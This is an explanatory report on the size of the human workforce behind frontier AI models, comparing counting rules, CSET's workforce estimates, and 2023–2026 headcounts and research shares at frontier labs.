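# The size of the human workforce behind frontier AI

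## How frontier AI is built and why its builders are counted

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. A small number of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such a company, or the division of a larger company that does the training, is called a frontier lab. Estimates of how many people contribute to the models vary enormously depending on who is counted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how governments could enforce an international limit on such research, repeats a rough 2025 estimate. The range runs from thousands of people, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. The estimate gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure.

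The answers differ because a frontier model depends on many earlier stages of work, and people disagree about how many of those stages to count. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power, places the few people who can design and train frontier models at the tip of "a very large pyramid of skilled workers". The workers below them serve finished models to users, maintain data centres or fit the models into businesses and government. The pyramid is hard to measure, partly because many programmers go straight to work without attending university and so don't appear in degree statistics.

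### From chip design to a released model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI and its suppliers disclosed a fair amount about how they made it. The supply chain begins with chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the model was trained on roughly 100,000 or more of the company's Grace Blackwell chips, in a post quoted by Fox Business in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. This step requires circuit designers and engineers who check the designs for faults before manufacture. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, where process engineers and technicians run the production lines. TSMC buys its lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML.

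Next, somebody has to house, power and cool the chips. OpenAI trained Astra at its Stargate site in Texas, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). That is most likely the Abilene complex. When Goldman (2025) toured it for Fortune a year earlier, the 800-acre site was half finished but already held tens of thousands of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing). Construction crews and electricians build such a site, and technicians and network engineers keep it running. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

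To program 100,000 chips together, engineers use software libraries, ready-made code that handles the mathematics of neural networks and splits the work across machines. Google DeepMind (2026) reports using JAX, a free library for numerical computing, and ML Pathways, Google's system for coordinating large numbers of chips, for its robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 2. Company engineers write much of this code, but anyone can send improvements to an open-source library, including students and hobbyists who are not on any lab's payroll.

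Training data adds another group of people. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Sources of the text included Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own web crawler, outside partners, people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, and synthetic examples that OpenAI generated with earlier GPT models. In a sense, a large share of the people who have ever written on the public web contributed to Astra. The estimates above reasonably leave them out, since they were not working on AI. Other contributors were working on AI. OpenAI and its vendors produced data specifically for training, and OpenAI hired "experienced professionals" to write examples of real office work. Anthropic uses data-work platforms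 to find what it calls crowd workers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, these workers pick the better of a model's answers, judge its safety and try to make it misbehave.

Before a lab commits its largest machines to one design, its researchers use smaller runs to test ideas such as a changed architecture, a new mixture of data or a different way of rewarding good answers. The computing power they use for this is called experimental compute. Most people picture this work when they hear "AI researcher", and it begins well before any particular model. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Pre-training is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts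 tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Alignment is the effort to make the model do what people intend.

The full training run comes next and can last three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Engineers monitor it because hardware fails and runs go wrong. AI models already do some of this supervision. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training.

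Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, which staff used to look for misbehaviour. It also describes work with Gray Swan, an outside firm that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Anthropic's testers for Mythos 5.1 included specialists with no other connection to AI. In one exercise, Anthropic paired five PhD biologists with language model experts to see whether together they could match world-leading specialists. In another, it compared the model with 57 people who had taken the same RNA design test. Those 57 gave the work a few hours or days and would not appear in a lab's staff figures, so it is unclear whether to count them as part of the workforce behind frontier AI.

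DeepSeek's published credits suggest that the workforce is mixed even among people who work closely on a model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), the technical report for one of the company's models, lists names under research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance.

### The general AI research threshold

A count of the people behind frontier AI also needs an end date, because AI systems are taking over more of the work. The count here ends at the general AI research threshold, the point at which AI systems can do all of AI research about as well as expert human researchers. The idea is common in the field, though the wording varies. For example, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes a critical milestone at which AI systems "can do the work of today's AI researchers".

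The word "whole" matters a great deal in that definition. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, reports how nine of the model's core contributors rated AI's ability to work independently on 11 kinds of research and development task, using a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying models reached level four, where AI plans and carries out the work within goals that people set. Designing model architectures and learning algorithms reached only level two, with no rating above three. Nine people judging their own project is thin evidence, but their ratings illustrate how a system could take over most of the hours of work in a lab and still fall short of the threshold.

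Being able to do the work is also different from being allowed to do it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes "handoff" as complete only once AI agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions, with no human involved. A lab could pass the research threshold and keep people in charge for years, or it could hand over authority too early.

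There is no agreed test for any of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics, but notes that existing evaluations mostly cover software engineering, which leaves out much of what researchers do, such as coming up with ideas and choosing among them. Some doubt that a sharp line is possible. One of the 25 researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed said, as quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it.

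Labs therefore use their own tests. Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress, and whether the model comes close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. On 1 September 2026 it answered no to both for Mythos 5.1. Two days later Brockman closed the briefing on Astra by telling reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another milestone without a settled test. The two statements concern different models and milestones, so they do not contradict each other. Evidence in Chan and colleagues indicates that Astra had not passed the research threshold either, since it failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can finish in hours or days. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect AI to run their research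 without people in 2027 or 2028.

So the count is still open, and it is cumulative. A count "up to the threshold" includes everyone who contributed before that point, even people who retired, changed jobs or died long before it. A staff list from the day itself would miss them. DeepSeek's credits show how quickly contributors can leave. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the report on the company's next major model, marks the names of people who have left the team. At least four researchers whose names are unmarked in the V3.2 credits are marked there, though their work is still part of the model.

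### Carl Shulman's tally of 2023

Carl Shulman made an early public attempt to add up the workforce in June 2023, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked him how AI might speed up its own development. Shulman began with the people doing that work at the time. He said they used computers, but computer time was not the main cost of designing chips at Nvidia or producing them at TSMC. Even at DeepMind, he said, salaries had until recently exceeded the computing bill for experiments. If people were the main input, it made sense to ask how many there were.

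He then went through them from memory:

| Group | Shulman's figure, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia staff designing AI chips | low tens of thousands |
| TSMC | more than 70,000 |
| DeepMind | about 1,000 |
| OpenAI | a few hundred |
| Anthropic | fewer than OpenAI |
| AI research overall, including Google Brain and Facebook's AI lab | thousands or tens of thousands |

He added "a lot of additional people" at suppliers such as ASML without giving a number. For AI research, he wanted to count people who develop new methods, not those who apply existing ones. He said that inventing the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, "definitely counts", but that tidying up one company's dataset probably does not.

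These figures are out of date, since the labs have grown several times over and Google has merged Brain into DeepMind. They were also rough spoken estimates, and a few minutes later Shulman referred to Nvidia's chip designers as "10,000+ people". The tally is still useful for its proportions. Nvidia and TSMC together come to at least 80,000 people and the three labs to fewer than 2,000, a ratio of more than 40 to 1, so the total depends largely on whether chip workers are counted. The 70,000 at TSMC is the company's whole workforce, most of whom in 2023 were making chips for phones, computers and other products with no link to frontier AI.

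Forecasters want to know the size of the human workforce because it is the human effort that automated researchers would have to match. If a lab could run 10,000 AI systems, each as productive as one researcher, they would double a workforce of 10,000 but add less than 1% to one of several million. Chan and colleagues use the smaller human figure. They compare the "thousands of researchers" at frontier companies with the AI workforce that one developer could run on its present computing power once AI reaches expert level, which they estimate would be equivalent to at least millions of top researchers. Shulman had a similar comparison in mind. Any error in the human count would carry over into the comparison.

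### Headcount, full-time equivalents and person-years

That number can be in several units, and mixing them up distorts the count as much as some disagreements about whom to include. Headcount is the number of people employed or taking part at a given date, whatever their hours or role. Full-time equivalents convert part-time work into the equivalent number of full-time workers. A person-year is the work one person does full time in one year, and it measures total effort over time.

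A project with four full-time researchers and two half-time annotators has a headcount of six and a full-time equivalent of five. If it runs for 18 months, it uses 7.5 person-years of work. If one researcher quits halfway through and a replacement starts the next morning, the headcount and person-years stay the same, but seven people have contributed.

Shulman's figures are headcounts. Author lists are closer to the seven. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, cites the 1,135 contributors Google listed for its Gemini 1.5 model in trying to estimate how many researchers the top companies have. Someone who helped for a fortnight can count the same on such a list as someone who spent two years on the model, so the list may greatly overstate the full-time effort. It also leaves out most of the people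 at Nvidia, TSMC and the data centres. According to the commentary, there is too little public detail about Anthropic and xAI to count their technical contributors even this way.

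## Deciding who counts as a contributor

After choosing a unit, anyone counting the AI workforce must still decide which people to include. They use one of four rules, often without saying which. A rule based on job content counts people whose own work is building AI. One based on causal necessity counts people without whom progress would have been slower. Apportionment counts part of a workforce, in proportion to how much of its output frontier AI uses. Full inclusion counts everyone upstream, regardless of what they were doing or for whom. Depending on the rule, the total can range from a few hundred people to most of the world's workers.

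### Counting by job content

Government statisticians have long decided who counts as research and development (R&D) staff by the work each person does. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for such statistics, includes only people who contribute directly to R&D. It counts researchers, technicians and managers who plan the scientific work, but not canteen staff, cleaners, security guards or the central finance department. An accountant who works for one research team counts, but an accountant in a general branch that handles several teams' budgets does not.

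Under this rule, direct contributors to frontier AI are people whose job is to design, train, test or improve frontier models. Everyone else whose work the models depend on is an indirect contributor. The number of direct contributors is usually in the thousands or low tens of thousands, because few organisations employ anyone to do this work.

The official definition fits AI awkwardly in places. The OECD treats a central computer department as indirect support, like a library, but the engineers who keep 100,000 GPUs working together in a frontier lab are much closer to the research than that. Agency workers are also a problem, because they count only if the research unit has a say in which individuals do the work. By that logic, an annotator would not count if a data vendor could replace them without asking the lab. The lab would still report the vendor's fee as a research cost, along with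 the wages of its canteen staff. A workforce estimate based on spending will therefore include people whom a count of research staff leaves out.

### Everyone upstream

Canteen workers feed the researchers, so leaving them out seems a little arbitrary. Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil* (1958) takes this reasoning about as far as it can go. It is the autobiography of an ordinary pencil, which begins as a cedar in northern California or Oregon. Loggers need saws and rope to fell the tree, so Read counts the people who made the steel and grew the hemp. He also counts the thousands who helped produce each cup of coffee the loggers drink, and the men who poured the concrete for the hydroelectric dam that powers the sawmill. The graphite comes by ship from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), so he includes the lighthouse keepers along the route.

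Read put the total at millions of people. He expected readers to object that including a coffee picker in Brazil went too far, and he answered, "I shall stand by my claim." The essay argues for free markets, which coordinate all these people without anyone in charge, and Read was not trying to produce a workforce statistic. But it shows the problem with including everyone, because every contributor has contributors. Counting the loggers means also counting their cooks, then the farmers who supply the cooks, and the rule gives no reason to stop at any particular step.

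Tracing GPT-6 Astra's supply chain leads from the electricians at the Texas data centre to the miners who dug the copper for their cables, and then to the people who grew the miners' food. After enough steps, the count includes most of the world's workers. It is then no longer specific to AI, since nearly the same people would be counted for a pencil or any other product.

In practice, people stop counting where it suits their purpose. The *AI Talent Report* (2025), from the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, includes technicians in chip factories and data centres in its hardware category, but not construction or electric power workers. Another possible stopping point is intention. Read observed that nobody along the chain does the work because they want a pencil, and one could likewise count only people who know they are working on AI. That is close to the job-content rule, and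 it makes the total depend on what people know. A technician on a chip line, for example, may not know which wafers will end up in a training cluster.

### Crediting part of a workforce

Apportionment, which counts people only for the share of their work that supports frontier AI, is a better solution. It includes the coffee picker, but only for a few seconds' work. Official statistics already treat money in a similar way. The OECD accepts that a research unit may have to split the cost of shared services between research and other activities.

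The total stays finite even though the chain of suppliers never ends. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on a model, and every business in the chain pays half its income in wages and the other half to its own suppliers. The lab's wages come to $50 million, its suppliers' wages to $25 million, their suppliers' to $12.5 million, and so on, so total wages never exceed $100 million. If a year's work costs $100,000 at every stage, the model took at most 1,000 person-years, of which 500 were at the lab. Real supply chains have profits, imports and very uneven wages, but the principle holds. Apportionment therefore tends to give totals above the labs' own staff but well below their suppliers' full payrolls, because chip companies, for example, sell most of their output to other customers.

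The weak point is deciding how to measure use. If use of PyTorch, a software library for building and training neural networks, were measured by downloads, students and small companies would account for most of it, and the frontier share would be tiny. If it were measured by computing time, companies with very large clusters would have a much bigger share. A financial calculation would give PyTorch's maintainers no credit for frontier AI, because the library is free, and the same is true for people who write for Wikipedia.

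### Whose absence would have slowed progress

Read's claim that neither the graphite miner nor the logger can be dispensed with is true of the two trades but not of any one miner, whom the mine could probably replace within a week. Counting everyone whose work is causally necessary for frontier AI has the same ambiguity. If all the world's electricians vanished, frontier AI would stop, but if one electrician changed jobs, nobody in a lab would notice. The count depends on whether one imagines removing people individually or in groups, whether the employer can hire replacements, and how long a delay has to be before it matters.

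In *Vim vs. VSCode*, a page of forum comments, Coelho asks how many technical AI researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier progress over the next year, assuming that those who quit are the ones whose departure would do the most damage and that the labs can hire replacements immediately. Framing the question this way settles most of the problem of who counts as a contributor.

The answer depends on how unevenly researchers contribute. Coelho wondered whether it was reasonable to assume about 10,000 researchers, with the top 20% making 80% of the contribution. In a Pareto distribution, the standard mathematical version of that pattern, the same split repeats inside the top group. The top 4% would then make 64% of the contribution, and the top 0.8%, or 80 people, would make 51%. Halving the pace would presumably take more than 80 departures, since replacements would do some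 of the work and colleagues would keep what they had learned. The 80–20 split is also a guess, so it isn't a reliable basis for an estimate. Still, the arithmetic illustrates how counting people by necessity could give hundreds, while counting them by job content gives thousands.

Taken strictly, the rule also has the strange consequence that some methods would have no inventors. If two labs discover the same training method within a month of each other, neither discovery was necessary, since the other lab would have supplied it, and neither team would be counted.

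More people took part in building frontier AI than were needed, because each frontier lab trains its own models and has to solve many of the same problems as its rivals. If four labs each put 50 people on a problem and arrive at the same solution, 200 people took part, but 50 would have been enough. The real overlap is surely smaller, because the labs try different approaches and a second attempt is useful when the first one fails.

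Some older evidence from physics suggests that a small workforce can be enough. *The Ortega Hypothesis (1972)* used citations to test the view, associated with the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, that large numbers of average scientists contribute substantially to scientific progress. It found that a relatively small number of physicists produced the work that later discoveries built on, and that even papers of minor significance drew disproportionately on eminent scientists. But citations are a poor record of who built the instruments or checked the calculations. Nor can anyone pick out the eminent few in advance, so a lab that wants the 80 most productive researchers may have to employ thousands to find them.

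Which workforce to use depends on the question. A count of the people whose work went into frontier AI should include everyone who took part, even if some of them duplicated others' work. The sufficient workforce, which excludes duplicated work, is more relevant for a comparison with automated researchers. A single company's AI systems would not have to redo what its rivals' employees had done, so a count of all participants overstates the human effort those systems would have to match.

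### Six hard cases

The table below shows how the rules differ for six people. It leaves out full inclusion because all six count as contributors under that rule.

| Person | Job content | Causal necessity | Apportionment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch maintainer | Yes for AI in general, no for frontier models | Possibly, if few others know the code | Frontier AI's share of PyTorch use |
| Graphics-chip engineer of 2005 | No | Unlikely as an individual | A very small share |
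| Fab technician | No | No, since the factory can train another | Frontier AI's share of the factory's output |
| Salesperson at a frontier lab | No | Perhaps, through the revenue | Unclear |
| Transformer inventor who has left the field | Yes, for the years of the work | Possibly, if nobody else was close | Large, but harder to fix each year |
| Wikipedia author | No | No | Close to zero |

The maintainer's role is the hardest to classify. The work is technical and clearly about AI, but it improves a general tool, so the maintainer is an indirect contributor to frontier models even if every lab relies on the code. Under the OECD's stricter test for volunteers, a non-profit institution can include them in its research staff only if they have skills comparable to an employee's, their work follows a plan, and the project could not go ahead without them. Someone who sends in one small fix a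 year would not qualify.

A technician in a chip factory does much the same job whether a wafer is for phones or for AI, so counting a fraction of that technician is more sensible than counting all or none. A salesperson at a frontier lab is on the payroll but does none of the research, so the lab's total staff overstates the number of direct contributors. Yet revenue pays for computing power, and one could argue that a very good salesperson speeds up research more than a mediocre researcher does.

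Removing one Wikipedia author's articles from more than 10 trillion tokens would make no measurable difference to a model, though removing all of Wikipedia might. The author also wasn't taking part in a research project. Under the OECD rules, even people who volunteer as subjects in clinical trials or lend a project their computers do not count as research staff. The author's text might be as useful in training as text by a professional whom OpenAI hires to write examples of office work, but only the professional's job was to produce training data.

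### How far back to go

The remaining two cases depend on dates. An engineer who designed graphics chips in 2005 did roughly the same job as an Nvidia chip designer does now, but customers then bought the chips mainly for video games, and AI researchers didn't widely adopt them until years later. Anyone who counts only today's designer is setting a cutoff date, since the two jobs are nearly the same. The transformer's inventors clearly contributed. Eight people published the design in 2017, and the only question is whether the count should go back that far.

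Official statistics avoid the problem by covering one period at a time, usually a calendar year. The OECD prefers a headcount on a fixed date and includes retired professors only while they are still active in research. On that basis, the inventor would be counted in 2017 but not in 2026.

A cumulative count up to the general AI research threshold has to include the inventor, so it needs a starting date. Without one, Read's problem returns, this time through history rather than along a supply chain. The transformer built on earlier translation systems, those built on decades of neural-network research, and all of it depended on calculus. One defensible start is 2012, when a neural network trained on two Nvidia graphics cards won a major image-recognition contest and much of the field changed course. That would include the transformer inventor and leave out the chip engineer's work of 2005.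 Starting in 1956, when researchers gave artificial intelligence its name, would add several generations of academics. An earlier start gives more weight to the people who had the ideas, relative to the engineers who scaled them up.

The starting date may affect the total less than one would expect, because the field has grown so fast. If the workforce doubled every three years, three-quarters of all the person-years ever worked would fall in the most recent six years. The choice of which roles to count has no such limit, since including the labs' suppliers can multiply the total many times over. An estimate needs to state the two boundaries separately, because "AI researchers since 1956" is broad in time, while "everyone at Nvidia today" is broad in role.

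### CSET's count of American AI developers

In June 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a US-wide count based on job content. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimated that about 519,000 people worked in AI development that March. Under CSET's older definition, the estimate was nearly 28 million.

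The new definition depends on two questions about a job. Does the role directly contribute to the technical development of AI systems? Does it require technical AI knowledge, skills and abilities? The answers combine as follows:

| Contributes directly? | Requires AI skills: yes | Requires AI skills: maybe | Requires AI skills: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Include | Include | Include |
| Maybe | Include | Exclude | Exclude |
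| No | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |

CSET's definition includes anyone who clearly helps to build AI, even without AI expertise, and excludes experts who don't help to build it. CSET gives the example of a project manager on a technical AI team, who counts, and a cloud database administrator, who does not. A PyTorch maintainer would almost certainly count, since the definition covers the software that AI models and applications depend on.

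Experts applied the two questions by hand to 1,023 job postings, reading the duties as well as the titles, and labelled 230 of them as AI development. That was too few to train a reliable classifier, so the team wrote more than 60 rough labelling rules. Some looked for keywords, counting "build machine learning pipelines" as evidence for AI development and the job title "attorney" as evidence against it. Others asked a language model about the posting. Software combined the results into provisional labels for 50,000 postings. The team used these labels to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict whether a posting was for AI development.

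The classifier labelled 99 of 108 hand-labelled test postings correctly (91.7%). Judging from the percentages Rathinam and Kinoshita report, it found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly flagged seven of the other 63. They then ran it on all 484.6 million US postings in their data from January 2010 to February 2026. It flagged 1.6 million, or about 0.3%, including 331,445 in 2025.

The accuracy figure does not rule out a large overcount. AI jobs made up 42% of the test set but are very rare among postings in general, so even a tiny error rate could inflate the count substantially. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary posting in every thousand, it would produce about 480,000 false hits, nearly a third of the 1.6 million. A test on 108 postings is too small to reliably detect an error rate that low.

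To get from postings to people, Rathinam and Kinoshita assumed that AI development makes up the same share of existing jobs in each occupation as it does of job postings. About 52% of data scientist postings were for AI development, for example, so 100,000 employed data scientists would count as 52,000 AI developers. Adding up all occupations gave the estimate of 519,000. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI roles. If employers are moving into AI quickly, new postings will contain a larger share of AI work than existing jobs do, and the estimate will be too high. Postings are also an imperfect guide because, as CSET notes, employers don't advertise every job and don't intend to fill some of those they do advertise.

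*The U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus and Mutis, 2021) used the older definition to estimate how many people could join an AI team, if necessary after a little training. It counted everyone in 54 selected occupations, whether or not they worked on AI, for a total of 14 million in 2018. The list included 1.35 million software developers, but also about 908,000 management analysts, 731,000 medical and health services managers, 316,000 graphic designers and 186,000 aircraft mechanics, who were included on the grounds that they could build or repair machines with AI in them.

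The 28 million figure is about 54 times the 519,000. Most of the gap comes from counting people who work on AI rather than everyone who could, but some probably comes from the data. CSET's *The U.S. AI Workforce*, a later update, used the old definition and census figures and put 10.4% of American workers in AI occupations in 2022. The 28 million would be around 16%, a large jump for four years. The newer study used job postings and online profiles from the data company Lightcast instead of the census, which may explain much of the rise. With the 2018 figure of 14 million, the gap would be 27-fold.

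Even 519,000 is far too many for frontier AI. CSET counts ordinary applications as "AI systems" along with models, so the figure covers a data scientist who builds a fraud detector for a bank and an engineer who adds a chatbot to a shop's website. Data scientists and data engineers are the most common occupations in the total, and managers such as vice presidents of engineering are also a large share. If frontier labs had 10,000 technical staff in the United States, those staff would be about 2% of that total.

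A narrower definition gives a much lower number. *Who is Building the Generative AI We Use?* (Napper and Magrini, 2025) used Lightcast's profiles to count people in dedicated AI engineering roles and found about 40,000 in the United States, mostly machine learning engineers. Amazon, Meta, Apple and Google were among the largest employers. This count includes many engineers who have never worked on a frontier model, and it can miss researchers at labs that give their technical staff generic titles. Both counts also cover only the United States, which leaves out DeepSeek's developers in China and Google DeepMind's in London.

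## Staff and researchers inside the frontier labs

The frontier labs employ far fewer people than CSET's total of 519,000 AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab, SpaceX's AI unit and three leading Chinese labs together have roughly 20,000 to 30,000 employees, of whom perhaps 7,000 to 16,000 work directly on the models. Both ranges are wide because only some of the companies publish a headcount, and hardly any publish how many researchers they have.

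### Headcounts lab by lab

Anthropic's figure is the most reliable because it comes from a share registration filing, and US law makes companies liable for false statements in these documents. The company was preparing to list on the Nasdaq in autumn 2026 and submitted *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites the registration filing in reporting that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024.

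The earlier number agrees with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024. According to the investment researchers at Contrary Research, he put the team at about 950, up from 300 less than a year before, and said the company had then deliberately slowed hiring to keep standards high. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter of the technology news site The Information, that Anthropic had 85 people at the start of 2023. The slowdown did not last, and the company has now grown more than 60-fold in under four years.

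Anthropic's growth from 940 to 5,300 employees in 21 months means its staff doubled about every eight and a half months. If few people left, half the staff arrived within the past eight and a half months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports a similar estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky, that the median employee has been at Anthropic for roughly nine months. Because Anthropic grew so quickly, its latest headcount overstates the past year's work. If growth was smooth, Anthropic would have had about 2,000 employees in September 2025, and its staff would have put in about 3,400 person-years over the following 12 months, not 5,300.

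OpenAI's total comes from the press. The company had about 770 employees in November 2023, when more than 700 of them threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that it had about 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. An exact figure exists for its UK subsidiary, because British companies have to file accounts. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) cites an average of 110 staff from those accounts, a few per cent of the company. In a fast-growing business, the average for the year will be lower than the year-end number.

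Google does not report DeepMind's staff separately, but press estimates from 2025 put the division at about 6,000. Any estimate depends on which Google teams count as part of DeepMind, so reassigning a team could change the headcount even if everyone kept doing the same job. The division's boundaries may be shifting. In August 2026, Google was concentrating its AI leadership in California and some London staff were leaving, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

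CNBC reported in October 2025 that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that trains Meta's models, had just under 3,000 people after Meta cut about 600 jobs there. That figure is more than a year old, so it may be out of date.

Even a rough headcount for xAI, now part of SpaceX, is hard to find. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that the company had dismissed about 500 of its roughly 1,500 data annotators, who label and correct training examples. That would leave about 1,000 annotators, plus an unknown number of engineers and other staff. Most rival labs buy annotation work from outside vendors, so xAI's payroll includes annotators and theirs mostly do not.

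Estimates of DeepSeek's headcount conflict. In June 2026 a source close to the company told the Chinese news site Ifeng that it had never had more than 200 people (姜 2026, *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？*, "What does DeepSeek's biggest expansion since its founding mean?"). In September the technology outlet QbitAI put the number at 300 to 500 (梦晨 2026, *DeepSeek一口气扩招150人！0个AI研究岗*, "DeepSeek adds 150 posts at once, none of them in AI research").

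Hiring between the two reports might explain some of the difference. DeepSeek announced on 25 June that it would at least double the staff of every department, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). But growing from 200 to 500 in eleven weeks would be remarkable, and the two reports may count different people. For example, DeepSeek accepts interns for all the posts it advertised in June, and a count with interns could be much higher than one without.

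DeepSeek was still expanding rapidly in late October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). 凤凰网 (Ifeng)'s *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人* (2026) ("DeepSeek will expand to 1,000 people this year") reports that an investor gave a target of 1,000 people by the end of the year. The same article gives figures for two Chinese rivals. Zhipu reported 883 employees in its 2025 share prospectus and may now have about 1,000. Moonshot AI has only about 300 and did not add staff even after its Kimi K3 model became a hit.

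| Lab | Staff | Date | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | Stock-listing filing, quoted in the press |
| OpenAI | about 4,500 | March 2026 | Press report |
| Google DeepMind | about 6,000 | 2025 | Press estimates |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | just under 3,000 | October 2025 | Press report |
| SpaceX's AI unit | about 1,000 annotators, plus other staff | September 2025 | Press report on one team |
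| DeepSeek | 200 to 500 | June to September 2026 | Unnamed source and press estimate |
| Zhipu | 883 | 2025 | Share prospectus, quoted in the press |
| Moonshot AI | about 300 | September 2026 | Press report |

In June 2023, Shulman put OpenAI at a few hundred people and DeepMind at about 1,000. Even a headcount from early 2025 can now be too low by a factor of five.

### How many of the staff do research

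Most of the recent growth has probably been outside research. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, sorted the jobs that the leading American labs were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work, which companies call "go-to-market", was the largest category at both. Its share had risen within a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

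Many of the new sales jobs are technical. Both companies were hiring engineers to help customers use AI, and these jobs made up 11% of open roles at Anthropic and 17% at OpenAI. These engineers may know a lot about language models and write code all day without helping to make the models, so a count of "technical staff" would include many people who don't contribute directly to frontier models.

OpenAI was advertising 21 roles in chip development, about 3% of its total, so it must have had roughly 700 openings. Research made up 7% of them, or only about 50 roles, compared with nearly 200 in sales.

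These figures describe the jobs the companies want to fill, and the mix of existing staff may be very different. Suppose a lab with 1,000 employees, 500 of them researchers, hires another 1,000 people, 12% of them researchers. It now has 620 researchers out of 2,000 employees, or 31%. Someone who estimated the research share from the postings would get 12% and miss more than half of the researchers.

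The number of postings can also differ from the number of hires. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single listing for a research engineer could lead to no hires, one or ten. Labs may well keep one general research listing open for months and hire repeatedly from it, while advertising each regional sales job separately. In that case, the 12% would understate the share of research roles even among new hires.

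The same arithmetic gives a rough research share for Anthropic. If half of its 940 employees at the end of 2024 were researchers, it had 470. The company has since added 4,360 people, and if 12% of them went into research, it now has 993 researchers (470 plus 523), or 19% of its staff. Even if all 940 of the original employees had been researchers, the share would be only 28%. Both results assume that a single month's postings represent nearly two years of hiring, and Anthropic probably hired a larger proportion of researchers in 2025, before its sales openings grew so much.

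They also leave out engineers. Denain and Hutcheson found that Anthropic was recruiting for a team that scales up training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise during reinforcement learning. People on such a team are direct contributors whether Anthropic's careers page lists them under research or engineering, and so are those who write the software that runs the training clusters. If there are about as many of these engineers as researchers, direct contributors make up about 40% of Anthropic, or roughly 2,000 people.

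DeepSeek's hiring shows how misleading job titles can be. The roughly 150 posts it opened in September were all in engineering, according to *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But some of the engineers will build the computing platform on which DeepSeek's agents train, and their work "directly determines" how varied and efficient that training is, according to the job advertisement reported by 梦晨. The posts add no researchers by job title, but they might add several dozen direct contributors if people are counted by the work they will do.

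DeepSeek also comes closest to having a known share of staff in research. The source who put its staff at no more than 200 said over half worked on algorithms. This comes from one unnamed person, but it is plausible for a company that gave away its models and had little to sell. Google DeepMind's share may also be high, because Google's existing sales organisation distributes Gemini. The share is probably low at SpaceX's AI unit, which was advertising 27 jobs in human data in March 2026, while Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had no openings for labellers.

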